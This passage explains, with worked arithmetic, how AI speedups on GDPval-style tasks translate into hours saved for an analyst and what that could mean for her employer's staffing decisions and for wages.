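Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them on tasks like GDPval's. If AI makes her 1.85 times as fast at those tasks, as in the calculation for GPT-5.2 Pro, they take about 8.6 hours. She saves 7.4 hours, or 18% of her week. A model whose output was never rated worse than a professional's would save her 11.5 hours, or 29%. The other 24 hours of meetings, phone calls and decisions would not change, so the claim that AI does 74% of her tasks would not justify dismissing her.

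An employer with five such analysts would save 37 hours a week, almost one full-time job. He could cut one job, keep all five analysts and take on more work, or let them do more thorough work in the same time. If AI makes the analyses cheaper and clients want many more of them, he might hire more analysts. The acceptance rate is the same in every case, so we can't use it to predict which he will choose.

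The order of the tasks also affects how much time AI saves. If AI can do three steps in a row, the analyst can often check the result once at the end. If those steps alternate with work that only she can do, she has to explain and review each one separately, and the reviews may take as much time as the AI saved.

Mertens and colleagues expect AI to take over some tasks in many jobs, while people keep the physical and interpersonal ones. They note that pay could rise or fall, depending on how much expertise the automated tasks require. An analyst who no longer formats tables can spend more time on the judgements that clients pay her for. If AI instead takes over the judgements and leaves her the formatting, more people could do her job, and her employer would have less reason to pay for her experience.
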